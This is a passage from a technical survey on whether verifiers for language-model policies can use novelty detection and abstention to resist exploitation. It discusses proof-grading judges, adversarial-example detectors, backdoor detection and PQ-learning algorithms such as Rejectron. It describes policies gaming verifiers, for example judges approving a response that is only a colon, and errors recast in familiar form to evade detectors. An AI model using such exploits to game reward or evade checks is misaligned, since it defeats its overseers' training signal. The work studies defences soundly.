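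Generative models seem better suited to the job, since they estimate the probability of the input itself. Li and colleagues show with a simple example why this isn't enough. Familiar data follow a bell curve centred on 0, and unfamiliar data follow one of the same width centred on 2. The true density of the familiar data treats −2 and +2 as equally suspicious, although the unfamiliar data lie mostly on the right. Its AUROC is 0.86. A badly wrong model, with its centre far to the left, simply ranks larger numbers as more suspicious and achieves 0.92. The best detector depends on the ratio

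P(input | unfamiliar) / P(input | familiar),

and a model of the familiar data supplies only the denominator. In tests with images, generative models that fitted the familiar data better weren't consistently better at detecting unfamiliar ones.

Most of these experiments used image classifiers, which are trained more narrowly than a verifier built from a language model, and Li and colleagues find that broad pretraining generally helps. Under their argument, a detector could still work well in one setting, as caution did on GSM8K, but we can't assume that a low novelty score means the input is familiar in every way that matters to the verdict.

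### Form and content

Even with perfect novelty detection, a developer wouldn't know whether an argument is valid. An argument's form (how it is built and presented) can be familiar or unfamiliar, and its content can be valid or invalid. The table shows what a detector that responds only to form would do in each case.

| | Valid content | Invalid content |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar form** | No flag, and the verifier is likely to approve correctly | No flag, so a false approval is possible |
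| **Unfamiliar form** | A flag prevents a false rejection but leaves a sound argument unjudged | A flag prevents a possible false approval |

The detector does not help with invalid arguments in a familiar form, which studies of proof grading suggest are common. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared seven language-model judges with 48 human experts on more than 1,300 proofs, which five language models had written for university-level problems. The most lenient judge, Llama 4 Maverick, passed 74.8% of the proofs that the experts failed. The strongest judge overall, GPT-5.2 Pro, passed 38.0% of them. *QEDBENCH* reports that lenient judges rewarded proofs that looked rigorous but contained broken logical steps. For two of the judges, scores also rose slightly with the density of mathematical typesetting.

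An overall pass rate can hide these errors. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs, and DeepSeek-V3 came closest, passing 72.2%. But it passed 39.6% of the bad proofs and failed 12.3% of the good ones. Out of 100 proofs, that makes about 13 false approvals and 8 false rejections, which partly cancel in the overall rate.

Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, also found over-crediting. Experts and six language models graded 435 proofs of competition problems from 0 to 7. Given only the problem and the proof, every model graded too generously, by 0.9 to 2.6 points on average. With a marking scheme for the problem, the models' average errors ranged from −0.4 to +1.0. The marking scheme helped because it specified what a correct proof must establish, which a novelty score does not.

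These two studies used unaltered proofs written by language models, so form and validity varied together. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, came closer to isolating invalid arguments in a familiar form. They inserted subtle errors, such as a lemma applied without justification, into correct reference solutions to six problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Each error corresponded to a points deduction in the marking scheme. When grading the resulting 48 solutions, two experts agreed with each other more closely than any of 20 language models agreed with them.

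Verifiers can also wrongly reject valid arguments that take an unfamiliar form. Gonzalez and colleagues interpret DeepSeek-V3's false rejections as a failure to generalise beyond standard proof templates. In algorithms, two other judges gave slightly lower scores than the experts, and the researchers suggest that they penalised correct pseudocode for departing from familiar templates. Judges might similarly reject a correct counterexample if a problem asks for a proof of a false statement. In complex analysis, several judges were harsher than the experts because they penalised proofs for leaving routine steps unstated, as specialists do. These cases suggest that unfamiliar forms lead to more errors, but the researchers didn't classify the proofs by form, so they can't say how many more.

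Novelty detection should help most with invalid arguments that take an unfamiliar form. An extreme example is a response consisting only of a colon, which some judges approve. A policy can avoid detection by presenting the same error in a standard form, so the benefit may shrink once the policy trains against the detector.

### What "argument form" could mean

The table assumes that a detector can measure form. The easiest definition of form is the surface of the text, meaning its wording, notation, length and layout. Token probabilities and prediction error already vary with these features, which explains why caution responded to a missing answer marker. But new notation doesn't make a proof harder to judge if the verifier can translate it, and a proof with a standard layout can contain an unusual inference.

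Form could instead mean proof strategy. A developer could label the training proofs by method, such as induction, contradiction or counting, and flag a new proof if its method was rare for that type of problem. This would distinguish a counterexample from an expected proof, but two proofs by induction can differ greatly in how their steps depend on one another. To capture those differences, the developer could represent each proof as a graph, with an arrow from each claim to the claims it supports, and compare its steps with those in the training data. Gonzalez and colleagues cite earlier work that converts mathematical reasoning into such graphs. But extracting the graph requires understanding the argument, so the extractor may miss the same gap as the verifier.

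For abstention, the most useful definition would count a form of argument as familiar if the verifier had accurately judged enough labelled examples of it. The verifier would then abstain on a routine style that it often misjudges, but not on an unusual style that it handles well. Someone would still have to decide which proofs share a form, and a new kind of flaw in a well-tested form would go unnoticed.

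Testing a form detector would require varying form and validity separately. Starting from a sound proof, one could write a version in different notation, a version with the same wording but one broken inference, and a sound proof by another method. A detector of proof strategy should flag only the proof by another method. One could then check whether the verifier makes more errors on flagged proofs than on the others, which would make the flag useful. Ospanov and colleagues already have a method for producing proofs with broken inferences, but they used it to test graders, not novelty detectors.

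In their experiments on caution, Yu and colleagues measured whether the final answer was right. In experiments on BSPO, Dai and colleagues measured agreement with a larger reward model's preferences. Both found that their novelty scores helped to identify unreliable rewards, but neither tested whether the scores track the form of an argument independently of its wording and validity.

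## Whether detecting a bad input is easier than judging it

Recognising that an argument is unfamiliar seems easier than deciding whether it is valid. A grader who has never studied topology can tell that a proof is about topology without being able to check it. If detection were easier in general, a verifier could get most of the protection of worst-case robustness by abstaining on the inputs it detects as bad. Researchers who study attacks on image classifiers also hoped that detection would be easier, and have tested this with experiments and proofs.

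### Ten detectors and an informed attacker

An adversarial image is one an attacker has altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. By 2017, nobody had found a reliable way to make classifiers label such images correctly, so several teams had built detectors to flag them instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers. Some used a second network trained to recognise altered images, and others looked for statistical traces of the alteration.

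Six of the ten detectors worked much less well than people had believed, even when the attacker ignored the detector. Once the attacker took the detector into account, all ten failed. Five added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images such as handwritten digits. Keeping the detector's parameters secret didn't stop the attack, because the attacker could train a similar detector and reuse the images that fooled the copy.

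One design gave the classifier an extra label for altered images. The classifier flagged 98.5% of altered digits when the attacker ignored this label. Carlini and Wagner then made the attack avoid the extra label too. The new attack succeeded every time, with changes to the images only about 10% larger than before.

Training a policy against a verifier with a detector sets up a similar search. If flagged answers get less reward, training favours answers that the verifier accepts and the detector doesn't flag. The policy has to find them by trial and error, without access to either network's parameters, which makes the search harder but doesn't change which answers are rewarded.

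### Turning a detector into a classifier

Tramèr (2022) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that a good detector would be about as big an advance as a robust classifier, so bad design may not be the only reason the ten detectors failed.

A detector, in this theorem, is a classifier that can also abstain, like a verifier with a third verdict. Let x be an ordinary input with the correct label y, and let the attacker replace it with any x̂ whose distance from x is at most ε. The two kinds of risk are:

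robust risk at ε = share of inputs x for which some x̂ within ε gets a label other than y

robust risk with abstention at ε = share of inputs x for which x itself doesn't get the label y, or some x̂ within ε gets a wrong label

Under the second definition, abstaining is an error on the original input but not on an altered one. If abstaining were never an error, a detector could get a perfect score by always abstaining.

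Tramèr proved that any detector with a robust risk of β at distance ε can be turned into a classifier that never abstains and has a robust risk of at most β at distance ε/2. The classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it gives a label, output that label.
2. If it abstains, search for an input within ε/2 of x̂ that the detector does label, and output that label.
3. If there is no such input, guess.

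To see why this works, take an input x on which the detector is robust at distance ε, and suppose the attacker moves it by at most ε/2. If the detector labels x̂, the label is correct, because x̂ is within ε of x. If it abstains, the search always finds something, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector labels x. The search might find a different input x′ instead, but the triangle inequality gives

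d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.

So x′ is also close enough to x that the detector can't mislabel it, and the classifier outputs the correct label. The distance halves because the attacker and the search can each move the input by up to ε/2.

Error-correcting codes have the same property. A code that repeats every bit three times can detect two errors but correct only one. Its only valid messages are 000 and 111, which differ in three places, so the code has a minimum distance of 3. If noise flips one bit of 000, the receiver gets something like 001, detects the error, and corrects it to the nearest valid message, 000. If noise flips two bits, the receiver gets something like 011 and can still detect the error, but the nearest valid message is now 111.

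The converse also holds. Given a classifier robust at distance ε/2, one can build a detector robust at distance ε. The detector labels x̂ only if the classifier gives the same label to everything within ε/2 of x̂, and otherwise abstains. If x̂ is within ε of x, the point halfway between them is within ε/2 of both. The classifier labels that point correctly because it is within ε/2 of x, so the detector either gives x̂ the same correct label or abstains. Tramèr states this result for any distance that satisfies the triangle inequality, but the proof needs a halfway point, which exists for images but not for two texts that differ in a single word.

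If we ignore computing time, the option to abstain only doubles the distance at which a classifier can be robust.

### Checking published claims

Tramèr used the theorem to check 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than any known. One paper claimed 75% robust accuracy at a distance of 2.9 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. This implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at a distance of 1.45, where the best known classifier reached only 30%. None of the papers claimed a breakthrough in classification. It is more likely that their tests were too weak, since most had tried only fixed attacks that did not account for the detector.

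Some defences come with a mathematical guarantee, so weak testing can't inflate their results. Their reported accuracies match the theorem closely. On CIFAR-10, the best guaranteed classifier had a robust accuracy of 39% for changes of up to 4/255 per pixel, and a guaranteed detector reached 37% for changes of up to twice that size.

Tramèr's check still applies to newer claims. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) reports that adding a detector to a hardened image classifier raised robust accuracy from 55.88% to 83.08% under an attack adapted to the detector. An attack counts as defeated in that figure if the classifier labels the image correctly or the detector flags it. To apply the check, one would subtract the detector's false-alarm rate on unaltered images and compare the result with the robust accuracy of the best classifiers at half the attack distance.

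### The role of computing time

Tramèr's classifier needs no more training data than the detector, but its search can take an impractical amount of computation. For example, a 300-word proof with a 10,000-word vocabulary has about 3 million neighbours that differ in one word and about 4.5 trillion that differ in two. An efficient detector could therefore exist even if no efficient robust classifier did. Tramèr doubts that this explains the published claims, because a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. If so, even an inefficient classifier as robust as those claims imply would be a surprise.

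Complexity theory gives one reason why checking inputs as they arrive might be easier than training a robust model. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) analyses a common type of neural network. An attacker has to find one nearby input that changes the label, which is an NP-complete problem. Robust training has to find parameters for which no such input exists, which belongs to a class of problems that most theorists believe is strictly harder. A defender can avoid the harder problem by waiting for an input, attacking it, and flagging it if a small change alters its label. The defender then has to solve only the attacker's original problem, while an attacker who wants to get past the check with a larger change has to solve the harder one.

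These are worst-case results, so they don't show how hard the problems are for typical networks. In Marro and Lombardi's experiments on small image classifiers, a pool of seven standard attacks overestimated the distance to the nearest input with a different label by only 2% to 5% on average. This suggests the check can be workable, though it can miss some attacks without an exact search.

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) avoids the search by bounding how fast the classifier's scores can change. Suppose one label's lead over another can change by at most 2 per unit of distance, and the attacker can move an input by up to 0.5. The correct label was ahead before the attack, so the wrong label can be ahead by at most 1 afterwards. A detector that abstains whenever the lead is 1 or less therefore catches every successful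 attack. But it also abstains on ordinary inputs with a lead that small, so it is useful only if most ordinary inputs have a larger lead.

*Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, by Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, compares detection with learning in a different setting, where the attacker tampers with the model. The attacker receives a random input, the trigger, and replaces a function with one that gives a different output on the trigger but agrees with the original on all but a small share of inputs. The defender sees a function and an input and must decide whether the input is a trigger.

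With unlimited computing power, the defender's success depends on the function class's VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. The VC dimension also determines how many examples are needed to learn a function from the class, so in this sense detection is not easier than learning. When computing power is limited, detection is sometimes easier. For decision trees of moderate size and uniformly distributed inputs, detection takes only as long as running one tree, which is faster than learning the tree. For general circuits, efficient detection is impossible under standard cryptographic assumptions.

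The positive results depend on the trigger being random. If the attacker could choose it, detection could fail even for very simple functions. A policy chooses the inputs it gives the verifier, even though it doesn't tamper with the verifier itself, so these results may not apply to policies.

Detecting an adversarial input can be harder than answering it correctly, which is called mitigation. *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) proves that the two tasks are equivalent for classification. Mitigation implies detection when each input has only one right label, because a defender who can find that label can detect an attack by comparing it with the model's label. When an input has many valid answers, a mismatch doesn't show that the model's answer is wrong. Under cryptographic assumptions, the paper constructs a task of this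 kind where mitigation is possible but detection is not. Approving or rejecting a proof is classification, so the equivalence is the more relevant result for a verifier.

### What carries over to arguments

Tramèr's theorem assumes that distance satisfies the triangle inequality and that the attacker's changes leave the right label unchanged. Rewording a proof could meet both conditions if the distance between two proofs is the smallest number of reversible, meaning-preserving rewrites needed to turn one into the other. Suppose a verifier judges a proof correctly and never gives a wrong verdict on any version up to ten rewrites away, though it may abstain. The theorem then gives a second verifier that correctly judges every version up to five rewrites away without abstaining. The second verifier rewrites the proof until it finds a version the original verifier can judge, much as a person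 might restate an unfamiliar proof in standard notation.

Each rewrite has to preserve the meaning exactly. If one rewrite in 50 introduces a mistake, there is an 18% chance that at least one of ten does. Abstaining on a reworded proof also has a drawback that Tramèr's definition leaves out. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) points out that when abstaining carries no penalty, defences may decline many slightly altered inputs that they could have labelled correctly. The paper penalises abstaining more when the alteration is smaller.

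A distance that counts changed words doesn't meet the second condition. "n is even, so n² is divisible by 4" is valid, but changing "even" to "odd" makes it invalid. A verifier that approves the original and rejects the altered version is right both times, yet the definition of robust risk counts the rejection as an error. The theorem remains true for this distance but isn't useful. One of the detectors Tramèr checked had a similar problem with images. It was supposedly robust to changes larger than the average distance from a handwritten digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could have turned one digit into another.

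A new form of argument, such as a counterexample where the grader expected a proof, is more than a small alteration of a familiar one. An ε large enough to cover the new form would also cover arguments with the opposite verdict. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that recognising new forms is either as hard as judging them or easier.

The theorem also does not apply to a novelty score on its own, because Tramèr's construction needs the detector's labels. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023), a paper about copying machine-learning models, extends the argument to unfamiliar inputs and finds the same limit. Robust novelty detection combined with knowledge of the labels implies robust classification, but a robust estimate of how common an input is does not. A verifier that uses a novelty score to decide when to abstain combines the score with labels, so the theorem applies to it for small,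 meaning-preserving changes.

### When a learner can recognise the unfamiliar

Other theory covers unfamiliar inputs that aren't small alterations. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) consider a learner that sees only familiar examples and must then sort a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar ones. They call detection learnable if some algorithm's error approaches the lowest that its class of detectors allows, for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration. If the pairs are unrestricted, no algorithm can do this except in trivial cases.

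One cause is overlap between the distributions of familiar and unfamiliar proofs. In the extreme case, the two kinds of proof look exactly alike. If 30% of incoming proofs are unfamiliar, the best rule is to flag nothing, which has an error rate of 30%. If 70% are unfamiliar, the best rule is to flag everything, which has the same error rate. The learner has to use one rule for both cases because its training data are the same in both, no matter how many examples of familiar proofs it gets. Flagging half of the proofs at random gives an error rate of 50% in each case, and no other rule does better in the worse of the two.

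Overlap is likely when a policy is trained against a verifier. A language model gives every text a positive probability, and training with a KL penalty changes those probabilities without making any of them zero. So if the verifier learned from the untrained policy's answers, the trained policy can still write all the same answers, only with different frequencies. A detector may still separate most old answers from most new ones, but it isn't guaranteed to approach the best possible error rate.

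Detection can also fail when the distributions don't overlap. Suppose arguments take a million equally common forms, all but one of them familiar. After 1,000 examples, the learner has seen at most 1,000 forms. To be sure of flagging the unfamiliar one, it has to flag every form it hasn't seen, which means flagging at least 99.9% of new familiar arguments. With enough examples it would see nearly all the forms, but if forms varied continuously and none recurred, it would never make progress. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) proves that detection can remain impossible in such cases even if the learner can use any detector and any number of examples.

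Fang and colleagues found that, for detectors based on standard neural networks, detection is learnable for all non-overlapping distributions only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Texts with a length limit meet this condition, but a limit of 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000 still allow about 10^4,699 texts. The number of training examples needed can grow with the number of possible inputs, as in the example with a million forms, so having finitely many inputs does not help in practice by itself.

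Several stronger restrictions do help:

- **A known gap.** Suppose every unfamiliar input is more than a distance τ from every familiar one. A detector can then flag anything further than τ from all its training examples. It never misses an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training set grows.
- **Smoothness.** If the density of familiar inputs can't change abruptly and drops to zero where unfamiliar inputs begin, few familiar inputs lie near the border. Flagging regions of low density then causes few false alarms.
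- **A short list of familiar distributions.** If only finitely many are possible, detection is learnable exactly when, for each of them, a single detector comes close to the best result against every unfamiliar distribution that might occur with it. This result also assumes that the inputs lie in a bounded region.

Garov and Chaudhuri prove that a known gap or smoothness is sufficient, but the number of examples needed may depend on the distribution. If the familiar inputs also lie in a region of known size, a number fixed in advance is enough, though it can be enormous. Covering a square with cells a tenth as wide takes 100 cells, covering a 20-dimensional cube the same way takes 10^20, and embeddings usually have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Real embeddings may occupy only a small part of that space, which would help explain why detectors often work better than the theory suggests.

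Restricting the shape of the region that familiar inputs fill can help less than expected. Suppose the region is convex, meaning it has no dents or holes. A natural detector accepts everything inside the smallest convex shape that contains the training examples. But if nearly all familiar inputs lie on the edge of a circle, that shape is a polygon that excludes almost all the other familiar inputs, however many training examples there are.

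*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the impossibility results to detectors that only have to rank inputs, as measured by AUROC. It concludes that no detector should be expected to work in every situation.

### Which versions of the claim survive

Detecting that an argument is unfamiliar is easier than judging whether it is correct when the argument is far from every familiar one and the detector's features reflect that distance. A response that consists only of a colon is a clear example. Li and colleagues don't regard detection as inherently difficult, but their experiments showed that the detector's features often don't reflect the distance.

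For small, meaning-preserving changes chosen by an adversary, the claim that detecting a bad input is easier than judging it holds only in a weak form. The option to abstain doubles the distance at which a verifier can be robust, and it may save a great deal of computing time. That saving could be valuable in practice, but it doesn't make up for a lack of training data.

Detecting a bad input is not easier than judging it when the input is an invalid argument in a familiar form. The argument isn't novel, so a verifier can recognise that something is wrong only by finding the flaw. Finding a flaw may be easier than certifying that there is none, and experiments have measured such a difference, but both tasks involve judging the argument.

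The learnability theorems also assume that the learner must choose a detector before seeing any unfamiliar input. A developer who trains a policy can collect the policy's unlabeled answers before deciding which ones to judge, and this information makes guarantees possible even for arbitrary inputs.

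## Guarantees for verifiers that may abstain on any input

Tramèr's theorem limits how far an attacker can move an input. Other theorems let the attacker submit any input, and the verifier protects itself by abstaining. These theorems instead make assumptions about the true grading rule, the labelled data and how long the verifier can wait before giving a verdict.

### Learners that may never err

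Rivest and Sloan (1988) give the strictest version of the idea in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*. Their learner takes labelled examples and produces a program that answers "yes", "no" or "I don't know". The learner is reliable if the program never gives a wrong "yes" or "no". A program that always answers "I don't know" would pass this test, so they also require that, with high probability, the program gives that answer on only a small share of inputs like those in training.

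Rivest and Sloan's method keeps a list of every rule that fits the examples and answers only when all the rules agree. If the true rule is on the list, a unanimous answer must be right. An ensemble of reward models contains only a few of the rules that fit its training data, so agreement among them is much weaker evidence that an answer is right. To keep the list manageable, Rivest and Sloan assume a teacher who breaks a complicated rule into simple parts and teaches one part per lesson.

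Requiring a verifier never to err is usually impractical. Suppose a proof is invalid exactly when some number computed from its text lies between two unknown limits, a and b. A verifier has seen 1,000 valid proofs and no invalid ones. For any new number, some interval contains it and none of the 1,000 numbers already seen. Some choices of a and b therefore make the new proof invalid and others make it valid, so the verifier has to abstain. It abstains on every proof with a new number, even if the new proofs come from the same source as the old ones. Similarly, Jyrki Kivinen proved in 1990 that a learner that must never err needs an exponential number of examples to learn rectangles, even when the inputs are spread evenly.

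"Knows what it knows" learning applies the same standard to inputs that arrive one at a time, in an order an adversary chooses. The learner may predict only when it is certain. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) points out that the number of abstentions can then be as large as the number of possible inputs. Later researchers allowed a few mistakes in exchange for fewer abstentions, but even intervals remain impossible to learn when the sequence is arbitrary.

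### Allowing a few errors

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) get around these results in *Beyond Perturbations* by allowing a small error rate and letting the learner see a batch of new, unlabeled inputs before it decides where to abstain.

In their main example, proofs are points on a line, and the verifier must learn which interval contains the invalid ones. If the training data include invalid proofs at 4 and 6 and valid ones at 2 and 9, the verifier can avoid all errors by rejecting everything from 4 to 6, approving everything up to 2 and from 9 upwards, and abstaining between 2 and 4 and between 6 and 9. If the training data include no invalid proofs, the interval could lie in any gap between neighbouring training examples. The verifier then counts the new proofs in each gap, abstains in every gap that contains more than, say, 50, and approves the rest. The interval fits inside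 a single gap, so the verifier approves at most 50 invalid proofs. It also rarely abstains on familiar proofs, because a gap that no training example fell into probably contains few of them.

The general definition, called PQ learning, involves two distributions. P is the distribution of the training inputs and Q is the distribution of the new ones. The learner receives n labelled inputs from P and n unlabelled inputs from Q. It outputs a rule h and a set S of inputs on which it will give h's verdict. It succeeds if

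share of P outside S + share of Q that is inside S and misjudged by h ≤ ε.

A PQ learner must achieve this with high probability for every P, every Q and every true rule in a known class C. The first term counts abstentions on familiar inputs and the second counts errors on new ones, so abstentions on new inputs are not counted.

### The Rejectron algorithm

The researchers' algorithm, Rejectron, takes its name from "rejecting" an input, which in their paper means abstaining on it. It works as follows:

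1. Choose a rule h from the class that fits all the labelled training examples.
2. Among the rules that agree with h on every training example, find the rule c that disagrees with h on the most inputs in the new batch, counting only those where the verifier has not yet decided to abstain.
3. If they disagree on more than a share ε of the batch, abstain wherever h and c disagree, and return to step 2.
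4. Otherwise stop, and give h's verdict on everything that remains.

In the interval example, suppose h approves everything, ε is 5%, and a batch of 1,000 proofs has 300 in one gap, 120 in another and no more than two in any other. In the first round, c is the rule that marks the first gap invalid. It disagrees with h on 30% of the batch, so the verifier abstains on those 300 proofs. In the second round, the verifier abstains on the 120 proofs in the second gap. In the third, no rule disagrees with h on more than two of the remaining proofs, so the algorithm stops and the verifier approves all 580.

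The error bound has a short proof. The true rule f is in the class and agrees with h on every training example, so f is always a candidate for c. If h still misjudged more than a fraction ε of the batch, f would disagree with h on those inputs and the algorithm would not have stopped. The bound holds for every batch, including one chosen by an adversary who knows h, the training data and the algorithm.

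The bound on abstentions takes more work. Rejectron never abstains on a training example, because every c agrees with h on all of them. Each round removes more than a share ε of the batch, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. The set S is therefore defined by a limited number of rules from the class, and a set that simple is unlikely to include every training example while excluding many other familiar inputs. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the share of familiar inputs it excludes is at most

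d/(nε),

where d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the class is. For intervals, d is 2. A smaller ε means fewer errors but more abstentions. The two bounds are equal when ε = d/(nε), which gives

ε = √(d/n).

With d = 100 and n = 10,000, this is 0.1. Ordinary learning, where new inputs come from the training distribution, has an error rate of order d/n, or 0.01 here. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes and distributions, no learner can improve on the slower √(d/n) rate by more than a constant factor, even with unlimited unlabelled inputs.

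These figures give only the order of magnitude. With the constants and logarithms in the theorem for adversarial batches, the guarantee for d = 100 and n = 10,000 is 0.53, which is nearly useless. Lowering it to 0.1 requires about 390,000 labelled examples and as many new ones. Rejectron may do better in practice than the theorem guarantees.

### Why the verifier has to see a batch

If a verifier decides in advance which inputs it will judge and misjudges even one of them, an adversary who finds that input can submit it repeatedly until the error rate approaches 100%. Each copy looks as normal as any other input, so only a verifier that sees the whole batch can detect the repetition. A confidence threshold calibrated before training has the same weakness.

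Goldwasser and colleagues trained classifiers on images of handwritten lowercase letters and found one misclassified image of each letter. They made 3,000 copies of each image, slightly changing the brightness of one pixel in each copy, and mixed the copies with ordinary letters. SelectiveNet, a network trained to abstain when unsure, had an error rate of 76.8% on this mixture. On a mixture of lowercase letters and unfamiliar capitals, its error rate was 0.8%, and it abstained almost only on capitals.

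A much simpler method worked on both mixtures. The researchers trained a second classifier to tell the training images from the new batch, and abstained on images that it confidently assigned to the batch. This is the most basic form of URejectron, a version of their algorithm that needs no labels to decide where to abstain. It is a kind of novelty detection that learns to recognize new inputs by training on them. It may abstain unnecessarily, since an input can be new and still easy to judge.

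Reinforcement learning suits this method because each training step produces many answers, and the verifier can wait for all of them before giving its verdicts. But the batch has to be large, because the best possible guarantee against an adversary is of order √(d/m) when the batch has m inputs and m is smaller than n. With d = 100 and 1,000 answers per step, that is 0.32. Pooling ten steps would lower it to 0.1, but the policy's rewards would then arrive only after ten steps.

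Tramèr's reduction doesn't rule out such a guarantee, because it requires a detector that stays fixed while the reduction searches for neighbouring inputs. Rejectron uses the batch to decide where to abstain, so its detector isn't fixed until after the attack.

### The price on unfamiliar answers

PQ learning limits abstention only on familiar inputs. For new ones, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that

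abstention on Q ≤ abstention on P + distance between P and Q.

The distance is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same set of inputs. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Suppose a verifier abstains on 5% of the starting policy's answers. If training moves the policy a distance of 0.6, the bound allows the verifier to abstain on up to 65% of the new policy's answers. If the policy moves far enough, the verifier may abstain on all of them.

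Some of this is unavoidable. If all the training proofs were about number theory, no algorithm could guarantee verdicts on topology. A second bound is more useful when the policy has changed how often familiar answers appear without producing new ones. If no answer has become more than Λ times as common, the verifier abstains on at most Λ × 5% of answers, which is 10% for Λ = 2. But in the earlier example, training made a type of bad argument 125 times as common, so the bound exceeds 100% and provides no guarantee.

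The error guarantee also weakens as abstention grows, because it limits wrong verdicts as a share of all answers, not of verdicts. If the guarantee allows wrong verdicts on up to 5% of all answers and the verifier judges 35% of them, its selective risk can be as high as 5/35, or about 14%. If it judges only 5%, every verdict could be wrong without violating the guarantee.

Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, avoid separate limits on errors and abstentions. As in Chow's rule, an error costs 1 and an abstention costs a fixed amount α. Their algorithm considers every rule that fits the training data and chooses where to abstain in the batch so that the highest cost under any of these rules is as low as possible. The expected cost per input is at most

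α × distance between P and Q + 2d log₂(3n)/n.

The second term shrinks at the faster rate d/n. The lower bound of order √(d/n) doesn't apply, because it concerns learners that must also limit abstention on P. With α = 0.2 and a distance of 0.6, the first term stays at 0.12 however much labelled data the developer collects.

### Is the true rule in the class?

All of these guarantees assume that the true rule belongs to the class C and that the same rule labels both familiar and new inputs. The second assumption is reasonable for proofs, since a proof's validity doesn't depend on which policy wrote it. It is less safe for human preferences, which might change when annotators see a new style of answer.

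The first assumption is much harder to defend for informal arguments. Suppose the class contains every linear rule on an embedding of 4,096 numbers. Its VC dimension is 4,097, so reaching an error rate of 0.1 would take about 410,000 labelled proofs, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Collecting that many may be feasible, but a linear rule can classify every proof correctly only if a flat boundary separates the embeddings of valid proofs from those of invalid ones.

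The developer could choose a larger class, such as all networks of a certain size, which is more likely to contain the true rule or something close to it. But a class of networks with billions of adjustable weights typically has a VC dimension in the billions, and the guarantee is empty unless there are many more labelled proofs than that. A small class requires fewer labelled proofs, but the guarantee probably won't apply.

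Suppose the class contains no perfect rule, and its best one misjudges at most a share η of the familiar inputs and of the new ones. Goldwasser and colleagues show that no learner can then guarantee that the rates of abstention on familiar inputs and error on new ones are both below √(η/8). With η = 5%, this limit is about 8%. Rejectron comes close to the limit, so its guarantee is respectable when the class contains a good approximation. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) gives a similar trade-off, in which halving the abstention rate on familiar inputs doubles the bound on errors.

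Training a policy can increase η. Suppose the best rule in the class errs only on one type of bad argument, which makes up 0.1% of the starting policy's answers. Then η is 0.1% and the limit √(η/8) is about 1%. If training raises that type's share to 12.5%, η and the limit both become 12.5%. The approximation has to hold on the answers the trained policy writes, and labelled data from the starting policy can't confirm that.

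### The cost of computation

Step 2 of Rejectron searches the whole class for the rule that disagrees most with h. Goldwasser and colleagues reduce this search, which looks hard, to ordinary training. They label each input in the batch with the opposite of h's verdict, add n + 1 copies of every training example with its correct label, and find the rule with the fewest errors on the combined data. Because of the copies, getting one training example wrong adds more errors than the rule could avoid on the whole batch.

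Finding the rule with the fewest errors is computationally hard for many simple classes of rules. A developer would instead use standard network training, which may miss the best rule. If training misses a rule that disagrees with h on many inputs, Rejectron stops too early and the error guarantee fails.

*Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan, 2024) gives faster algorithms for several classes, including linear rules and decision trees. For a fixed error rate, its algorithm for linear rules runs in time polynomial in the number of features, while earlier methods took exponential time. The algorithms assume that the training inputs follow a known, simple distribution, such as a bell curve with independent features, but the new inputs can be anything. The paper also covers learners that accept or refuse a whole batch. Earlier learners of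 this kind could refuse a batch after a tiny shift in the distribution, but the paper's learners tolerate a moderate shift.

### Answers that arrive one at a time

Some verifiers must respond to each input as it arrives, without waiting for a batch. Goel, Hanneke and colleagues study a sequence of T inputs in which most may come from a fixed distribution, but an adversary can insert any input at any point. The learner gives a verdict or abstains, then receives the correct label. Its loss counts every wrong verdict and every abstention on an input from the fixed distribution, but not abstentions on inserted inputs. The learner isn't told which inputs the adversary inserted.

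If the learner is given the fixed distribution, it can keep the expected number of errors over T inputs below d² ln T and the expected number of penalized abstentions below 6d. For d = 10 and a million inputs, these bounds are about 1,400 errors and 60 penalized abstentions, however many of the inputs the adversary inserts.

The algorithm tracks the rules that fit the labels so far and measures their variety as the probability that they can label k random familiar inputs in every possible way. The number k starts at d and falls as the algorithm eliminates rules. For each new input, the algorithm computes how much variety would remain if the label were "valid" and if it were "invalid". It abstains if both values are at least 60% of the current one, and otherwise gives the verdict with the larger value. A wrong verdict then reduces the variety by more than 40%, so few possibilities remain after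 a small number of errors.

Unlike a learner that is not allowed to err, this one learns from its mistakes. But it needs the correct label after every verdict, though not when it abstains. A proof verifier trained this way would need someone to grade every proof it judged, which is the work it was supposed to save.

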